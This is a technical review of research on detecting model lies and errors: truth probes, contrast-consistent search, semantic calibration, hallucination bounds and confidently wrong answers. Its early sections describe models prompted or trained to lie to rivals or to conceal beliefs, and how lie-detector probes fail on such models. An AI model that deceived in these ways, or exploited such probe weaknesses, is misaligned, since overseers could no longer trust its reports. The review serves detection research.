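Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a game to separate the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be learning either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true number is *a*, its AUROC for the required answer must be 1 − *a*.

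In a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to rivals, one probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number, but the hidden states still contained that information. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, though it had about twice as many training examples. The model could have copied the number from the prompt, so the experiment does not show that models still represent the truth when they lie about facts they have to recall.

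In a related test, Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to deceive rivals, and two probes' perfect accuracy on honest text did not predict their performance on lies. Both probes classified every new ally conversation correctly under the same prompt, but their AUROCs on rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same idea to eight probes from earlier research. In each of three tests, truth goes against a property that usually accompanies it:

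- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes the most likely continuation.
- A character's belief: the prompt assigns the model a character with a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but does not tell it to express that belief.
- Obedience: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

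All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. This result is encouraging, although the same team designed both the probe and the tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues also had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Many of the earlier probes failed to flag the characters' false answers. These probes did particularly badly when the true answers appeared under the same character prompt, because they could no longer use the prompt to tell true answers from false ones.

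Whether these answers are lies depends on whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the beliefs of the default assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that only plays a character and one that has become it. On that view, a false answer might sometimes be sincere.

### A search without labels

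Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has the same problem, even though it uses no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for "Yes" and "No" sum to one and are not both near 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also satisfy this condition.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, for instance whether it has an even number of words, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability p⁺ = h and the "No" text p⁻ = 1 − h. The two losses are

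consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The final output, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h. This probe has the best possible score, but its output only indicates whether the question has an even number of words.

The theorem shows that such probes exist but does not show that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute h from the hidden states. If several properties fit equally well, the probe that training finds depends on which property is most prominent.

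Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS probes can respond mainly to negation. They ran CCS on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". In LLaMA 30B's last layer, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. Both CCS losses were close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Subtracting each group's average hidden state did not remove this difference between affirmative and negated sentences, though it should have.

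Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added other distractions. They used CCS probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

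The task in a further experiment was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not state her opinion on each text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them matched her wrong answers on texts about companies.

These results do not prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt says that Alice thinks a review is positive, and then ends with "positive" or "negative", a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the two words match.

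Farquhar and colleagues argue more broadly that stricter consistency conditions would not help identify a model's own beliefs. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different people believe, such as members of a political party or followers of a superstition. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so consistency cannot distinguish the model's own beliefs from the others. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there are few enough sets for researchers to examine one by one, because so many different points of view are useful for predicting text.

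### Models with hidden beliefs

By a common definition, a model lies if it states something false while believing otherwise. Testing a lie detector therefore requires knowing what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most of the families, it found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to give that reply automatically.

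Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The belief appeared in the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, models of this kind acted on the belief in 60% or 78% of cases on average, depending on the version of Qwen.

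The table compares three detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. The figures are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies as honest, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
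|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first row shows why ranking and thresholds need separate tests. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its classifications were hardly better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold did not work well for the new models.

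The probe on the answer itself also did poorly when a prompt told the original Qwen models to hide the user's gender. It therefore had trouble with this kind of lie in general, and training was not the only reason for the drop. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the same prompt, so its decline probably came from training.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other kinds of audit.

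### Belief or a correlate of the labels?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and invests according to his own view. A probe might likewise turn information in the hidden states into good probabilities that play no part in the model's computation.

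CCS outputs are even harder to interpret as degrees of belief. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a claim and its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, however uncertain the model is.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out four requirements for a representation to function as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

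Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. It is needed because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, not on a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The check therefore cannot rule out that the representation tracks some other property that accompanies truth on those questions.

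A coherent method should treat a claim and its negation consistently, and it should also give a reworded statement the same score. If it works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and". The evidence is mixed. Typos and translation weaken the separation between true and false statements, but Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B.

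Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model could track truth differently in every subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a subject that has no labels.

A model uses a representation of truth if it relies on that representation when choosing its output. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model uses the representation, shifting the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make it more likely to recommend the newspaper. Such tests are hard to design because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims, and even a model that intends to deceive needs accurate beliefs.

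So far, the directions that best satisfy uniformity are not the ones that best satisfy use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shifted Llama 8B's hidden states along different truth directions while the model compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7%, perhaps because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. These effects are small, and they mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured.

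Another approach is to infer beliefs from behaviour. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve with capability. This supports attributing beliefs to such models, but does not show that a truth probe detects those beliefs.

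A probe does not have to track a model's beliefs to be useful for checking facts. A probe that tracked them perfectly would mark every misconception the model had learned as true, whereas one that tracks a correlate of the labels could be more accurate than the model's beliefs. But that correlation may fail on new kinds of claim, and the failure will go unnoticed if nobody can label those claims.

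## When should a model's agreement with itself match its accuracy?

Researchers train most truth probes on labelled statements, which ties the probes' scores to truth at least on those statements. Agreement among sampled answers isn't linked to truth in this way. If a model answers "Canberra" in 35 of 50 samples, its semantic confidence (the share of samples in the largest meaning cluster) is 0.70, but the definition doesn't guarantee that answers with this confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless found that base models' semantic confidence is often close to their accuracy, and they have a theory of when it should be.

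### Semantic calibration

The theory begins with a function that assigns each answer string to a meaning, as clustering does. Semantic confidence, written c(x) for a question x, is the total likelihood of all the strings with the most probable meaning. A model is semantically calibrated on a collection of questions if

P(the top meaning is correct | c(x) = c) = c, for every value c

A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. This definition of calibration ignores the probabilities of all the other answers. Calibration for every meaning at once would be much harder, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it of language models.

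### Why miscalibration should be easy to remove

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P(y | x), where y is the text that actually follows x. Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower the top meaning's share to 0.6 and raise everything else from 0.3 to 0.4, keeping the proportions within each part the same.

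Where the top meaning is right, the probability of the correct string falls by a factor of 6/7, which adds 0.154 to the loss. Where it is wrong, the probability of the correct string rises by a factor of 4/3, which subtracts 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

An overconfident model could predict text better by lowering its confidence, without learning any new facts. An underconfident model could improve similarly by raising its confidence. A long training run that minimises prediction loss should make these corrections, and a model with none left to make is calibrated.

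The difficulty is that a language model has to make this change one token at a time. Let r be the factor by which the odds of the top meaning must fall, here (0.6/0.4) / (0.7/0.3), or 0.643. The new probability of a next token t is then proportional to

P(t | text so far) × [1 − (1 − r) × g(t)]

where g(t) is the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning if t comes next. If that meaning is Canberra, the first token might change as follows:

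| First token | Original probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.20 |

After "The", the same rule lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6. The total for Canberra is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

To apply the rule, the model must estimate at the first token how confident it will be in its answer, since that determines r. It also needs g for each possible token, but it does not need the right answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a base model can estimate its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

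### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. A more general theorem covers models that are only close to calibrated.

Earlier theoretical work supports the claim that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best network of a slightly larger size would gain little from any of them. Actual training may not reach that best network, so this work does not prove that pretraining finds every adjustment a model could easily learn.

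The link between foresight and ease of learning is also partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the forecasts g. This shows that the adjustment is simple to represent, but not that a model will learn it in training. The evidence for the claim as a whole is experimental.

### Base models that answer directly

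Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K (grade-school maths) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths). They put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. For maths, a program usually extracted and compared the final answers, while another language model grouped answers to the other questions by meaning.

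Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated. This included models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose. A small model can be calibrated by spreading its answers widely on the many questions it cannot answer. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size, but on a different task, in which they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

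A further experiment tested whether foresight predicts calibration. The researchers gave each model a small set of extra trainable weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and trained it to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. The best loss the adapter could achieve is the model's semantic entropy, so any excess measures how badly the model foresees its own answers:

gap = (adapter's average loss) − (semantic entropy)

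Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three response styles on GSM8K, models with a small gap were well calibrated. The gap was large for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This fits the theory, and the test predicts calibration without using correct answers. But 15 results from one model family and one dataset cannot distinguish a lack of foresight from other effects of reasoning.

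### After post-training

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train a model on something other than cross-entropy loss. A model rewarded only for being right does best by always giving the most likely answer, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. If those answers are right 60% of the time, the model's semantic confidence is 1 but its accuracy is 0.6. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, is lowest when confidence is also 0.6.

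Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses, which still uses cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Post-training therefore does not necessarily harm calibration. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it is consistent with the argument about rewards.

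Researchers had seen the same pattern earlier in multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots, which Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less well calibrated afterwards.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their post-trained model's calibration on three different tests by raising its temperature to 2.5. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 without changing which option is more likely. A single temperature can correct a model that is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, but not one that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature cannot fix.

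### After step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering worsens calibration even in base models. On both sets of maths problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first, so the subject alone does not explain the miscalibration. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

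The underconfidence arises when the most common answer is nearly always right but only a modest share of attempts give it. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the answer 18 and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The semantic confidence is 0.60. If the most common answer to problems like this is almost always correct, the accuracy is close to 1 and the confidence is about 0.4 too low.

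Self-consistency, the majority vote over sampled solutions, relies on the same pattern. The better the vote works, the more the winning answer's share of the votes understates the probability that the answer is correct.

The theory explains why calibration can fail when a model reasons before answering. If the model could predict its final answer in advance, it would have little need to reason, so the problems where reasoning helps are also those where its answer is hard to predict. The theory does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident, and results for post-trained models show both. Neither of the theory's conditions holds for a chatbot that has had reinforcement learning and reasons before it answers, so its semantic confidence needs checking against known answers before anybody reads it as a probability.

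### Whose answers count as correct?

Cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching text, and text can be wrong. Suppose 60% of the training documents that name Australia's capital give it as Sydney. A base model would minimise its loss by answering Sydney with probability 0.6. If the reference answers came from the same documents, the model would be calibrated, because Sydney would count as correct 60% of the time. It would be miscalibrated if they came from an atlas, because Sydney would never count as correct.

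The theory strictly applies only when the test questions and answers follow the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that large base models behave as if they had been trained on ordinary trivia and maths datasets, because their training text is so varied. They expect that these models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. This may depend on the question format, since Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered options.

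Errors can also cancel out in an average over many questions. If a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 in both history and chemistry, but is right 80% of the time in one and 60% in the other, it looks calibrated on an equal mix of the two. Training would remove the discrepancy only if the model could tell the subjects apart and easily learn a separate adjustment for each. A model can easily tell trivia from maths, but a user may care about a much narrower category, such as drug doses for children.

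### Calibrated models still state falsehoods

A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time, as long as its confidence is low. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its semantic confidence is about 0.3% and its top answer is right about 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though more than 99% of the dates it writes are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates.

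Kalai and Vempala had already shown that a model that predicts text well must produce some falsehoods of this kind. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict from other facts. They assume ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one such fact per document. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on n documents satisfies

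hallucination rate ≥ F₁ − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

F₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. By a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, it estimates the chance that the next document contains a new fact. If 200 of 1,000 documents contain a fact that appears in no other, that chance is about 20%. About 20% of the output of a model that matches the language must therefore be statements it has not seen. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

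Miscalibration here means a mismatch between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in the language, measured over groups of statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. Tests of semantic calibration instead compare a confidence score with accuracy on a set of questions, so a good result on them does not establish that miscalibration in this sense is small.

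The theorem describes a trade-off between falsehoods and miscalibration, so falsehoods are not inevitable. A program that only repeated its training facts would never state a falsehood. But it would put all its probability on known facts, which have only 80% of the probability in the language, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.2 and the theorem's lower limit would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a program that consults a database and a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

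The constant of 300 makes the original bound weak for some facts. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so that term alone is 0.82, and the bound is informative only if more than 82% of birthdays appear once. The 2025 paper proves a tighter version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ is miscalibration. With s = 0.20, E = 364, N = 1 billion and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate hardly exceeds s, so the bound cannot be much higher.

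Neither version applies to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Facts that appear many times add nothing to F₁ or s, and Kalai and Vempala observe that a published article's title usually appears in many places. Something else must therefore explain invented references, such as a model having too little capacity to store every title.

### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues obtain a more general bound by turning a language model into a judge. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are drawn at random from E plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model's likelihood for it is above 1/E. If V is the number of valid statements, then

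error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model has given that error a likelihood above 1/E and so generates it more than 1/E of the time. If the judge rejects valid statements, each has a likelihood of at most 1/E, so the model generates all of them together with a probability of at most V/E. But a calibrated model must generate low-likelihood statements about as often as they occur in the language, so most of the ones it generates must be errors.

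If the judge misclassifies 10% of statements and the last two terms are small, the model must generate errors at least 20% of the time. For birthdays that never appear in the training data, the judge is no more accurate than chance, and nearly every date the model generates is wrong.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution assigns to them. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss as the likelihoods of those statements are rescaled. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would therefore lower the loss. The theory of semantic calibration uses much the same reasoning, but this argument needs calibration at only one threshold.

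The judge in this theorem uses only likelihoods, so the bound leaves open whether P(True) or a truth probe could detect some of the errors that the same model generates.

### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why the false share rose only half as much as the share of facts seen only once.

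Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating part of the training data. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an early Google language model, on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false output by roughly 40%. They suggest that the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so generated uncertain ones less often.

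With the repetition, however, accuracy stayed at about its previous level instead of continuing to improve when the researchers asked for particular facts. For two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. These results are consistent with a lower bound, because more miscalibration makes a lower rate of falsehood possible but doesn't guarantee it. The experiments support the predicted link with facts seen once, but they used small models and artificial data.

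### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

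They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score is −1 with an 80% chance of being right and 0.5 with a 95% chance. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A tester can check this by varying the threshold, without asking the model for a probability or grouping answers by meaning.

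The argument about scoring is sound, but it is about the best strategy on a test. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much such scores influence what developers train their models to do. Rewarding guessing is also different from rewarding overconfidence, since a model could guess and still say it is only 10% sure.

One test that does penalise wrong answers shows how much current models differ. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or refusals:

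hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) nevertheless ranks Astra second for the share of questions answered correctly, so answering more questions correctly evidently does not make a model more likely to decline the ones it cannot answer.

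Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 54 to 48 on the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%, while Opus was right on about 65% and wrong on 17%. Opus would therefore rank higher if only right answers counted.

These rates measure how readily a model answers, not how well calibrated it is. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and one that labelled each guess as unlikely would still have a high rate. But the developers of all these models face much the same public tests, which reward guessing, and the rates still range from 4% to 59%. This suggests that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models guess.

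## Why can a model be consistent, confident and wrong?

Semantic entropy is zero whether a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" in all ten samples or "Canberra" in all ten. It is designed to detect confabulations, which change on resampling, so it misses errors that a model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that all ten samples were identical in about 12% of the cases where Llama 3 8B Instruct answered wrongly on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

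Taking more samples from the same model gives a more precise estimate of its answer distribution, but does not correct that distribution if a false answer is the most probable one. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4, a majority vote picks the wrong one 68% of the time with 5 samples and 93% with 51. The samples in this example are independent, and they agree only because each is more likely to give the wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this kind of agreement from any further correlation between samples.

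Token probabilities expose some of these errors. Pawar and colleagues examined questions for which all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning. On six of seven datasets, wrong answers had higher median token-level uncertainty than right ones. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty than the median right answer.

Li and colleagues instead changed the model by training it on several wordings of each correct answer. Its answers then varied more in meaning, mainly on questions it got wrong. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, this training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to as much as 0.816, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For Qwen2.5 7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain. It raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and training on several wordings raised it to 0.839.

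Whether any other method can catch a repeated error depends on what caused it.

### Falsehoods that are common in text

A model trained to imitate text can learn a popular misconception as readily as a fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the false answers from their training text.

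Recent models do much better, at least when they only have to choose between two answers. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) added this format to the benchmark because the correct answers in the old multiple-choice version were too easy to guess. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the old version without seeing the questions.

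*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach human accuracy on the new version, but that the wording of the answers can reveal which one is correct. A classifier trained on six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, chose correctly 69% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation mattered most, because the right response to a question about a myth is often a denial. This weakens a high score as evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions. Free-text answers avoid this particular problem. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting errors by comparing models, uses the benchmark that way and checks each answer against lists of accepted answers and known false ones.

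Sampling and likelihood cannot distinguish a misconception from a fact if the model assigns both a high probability. P(True) could distinguish them if the model has also learned that the misconception is false, which is plausible for famous misconceptions because many texts debunk them. A truth probe could use the same information if its training labels lead it to detect truth instead of style.

Namjoo and colleagues tested that condition by training linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, with TruthfulQA's answers as labelled data. They then applied the classifiers to 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions, in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer only 27% of the time, far below chance. A second version, trained on 476 question pairs chosen to remove most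 of the stylistic difference, scored 45%, so the first had evidently learned a good deal about style, but the second was still no better than guessing. On ordinary factual questions, the first version scored 63% and the second 61%.

### Prompts that change a known answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where it does so with high certainty. Their procedure has three steps:

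1. Ask a trivia question after three solved examples, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference.
2. Ask again with a different introduction and one solved example, using greedy decoding. One introduction is a child's request for help with a school project. The other is a story with spelling mistakes about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test.
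3. If the new answer is wrong, measure the model's certainty in it.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold T that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

T = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

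Suppose four wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and four right ones have 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 misclassifies only the wrong answer at 0.9, so one of the four errors counts as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are much more common in practice, so using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain.

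Between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions the model knew were above the certainty threshold. For example, if a model wrongly answers 10% of the questions it knows when the prompt is changed, and 30% of those errors are above the threshold, it makes a confident error on 3% of the questions it knows.

"Certain" is also relative here. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child's request, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. The post-trained version is stronger evidence that a model can be confident and wrong, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

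One objection to this experiment is that its prompts were odd. The follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore used 56 prompts that resembled everyday requests and that human raters judged to be neutral. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors were still made with certainty. Even an instruction to be accurate can change an answer. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

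The other objection is that a model might give six matching replies without knowing the answer. The researchers tested this by steering, which adds a difference-of-means vector (the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones) to the model's internal activations as it writes. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On trivia, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had answered correctly six times, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference is clear, but steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected, so it cannot confirm that a model knew any particular answer.

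Sampling repeatedly with the same misleading prompt repeats the problem. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, this method missed more of the errors than the other certainty measures did. Changing the prompt should work better. In HACK, the Jaccard similarity between the errors under two kinds of prompt (the number of shared errors divided by the number of errors under either) was 0.29 to 0.47. If both prompts cause equally many errors, 45% to 64% of the errors under one recur under the other, so rewording would expose roughly half. The errors made with certainty recurred more often than randomly chosen sets of errors, which suggests that they are not just noise.

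Truth probes did best of the methods HACK compared. Measures of certainty detected errors well overall but missed many that the model made with certainty, whereas probes detected these errors nearly as well as errors overall. Including more of these errors in the training data improved the probes further. All the models in these two papers were released in 2024 and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

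### Facts that have changed

A claim can become false without any change in the model. A model whose training data ended before September 2022 would name Elizabeth II as the British monarch. That answer was correct on 7 September 2022 and wrong on 9 September, after her death. Given the same prompt, the model has the same hidden states, token probabilities and distribution of answers on both days, so any confidence score computed from them is also the same and can't detect the change.

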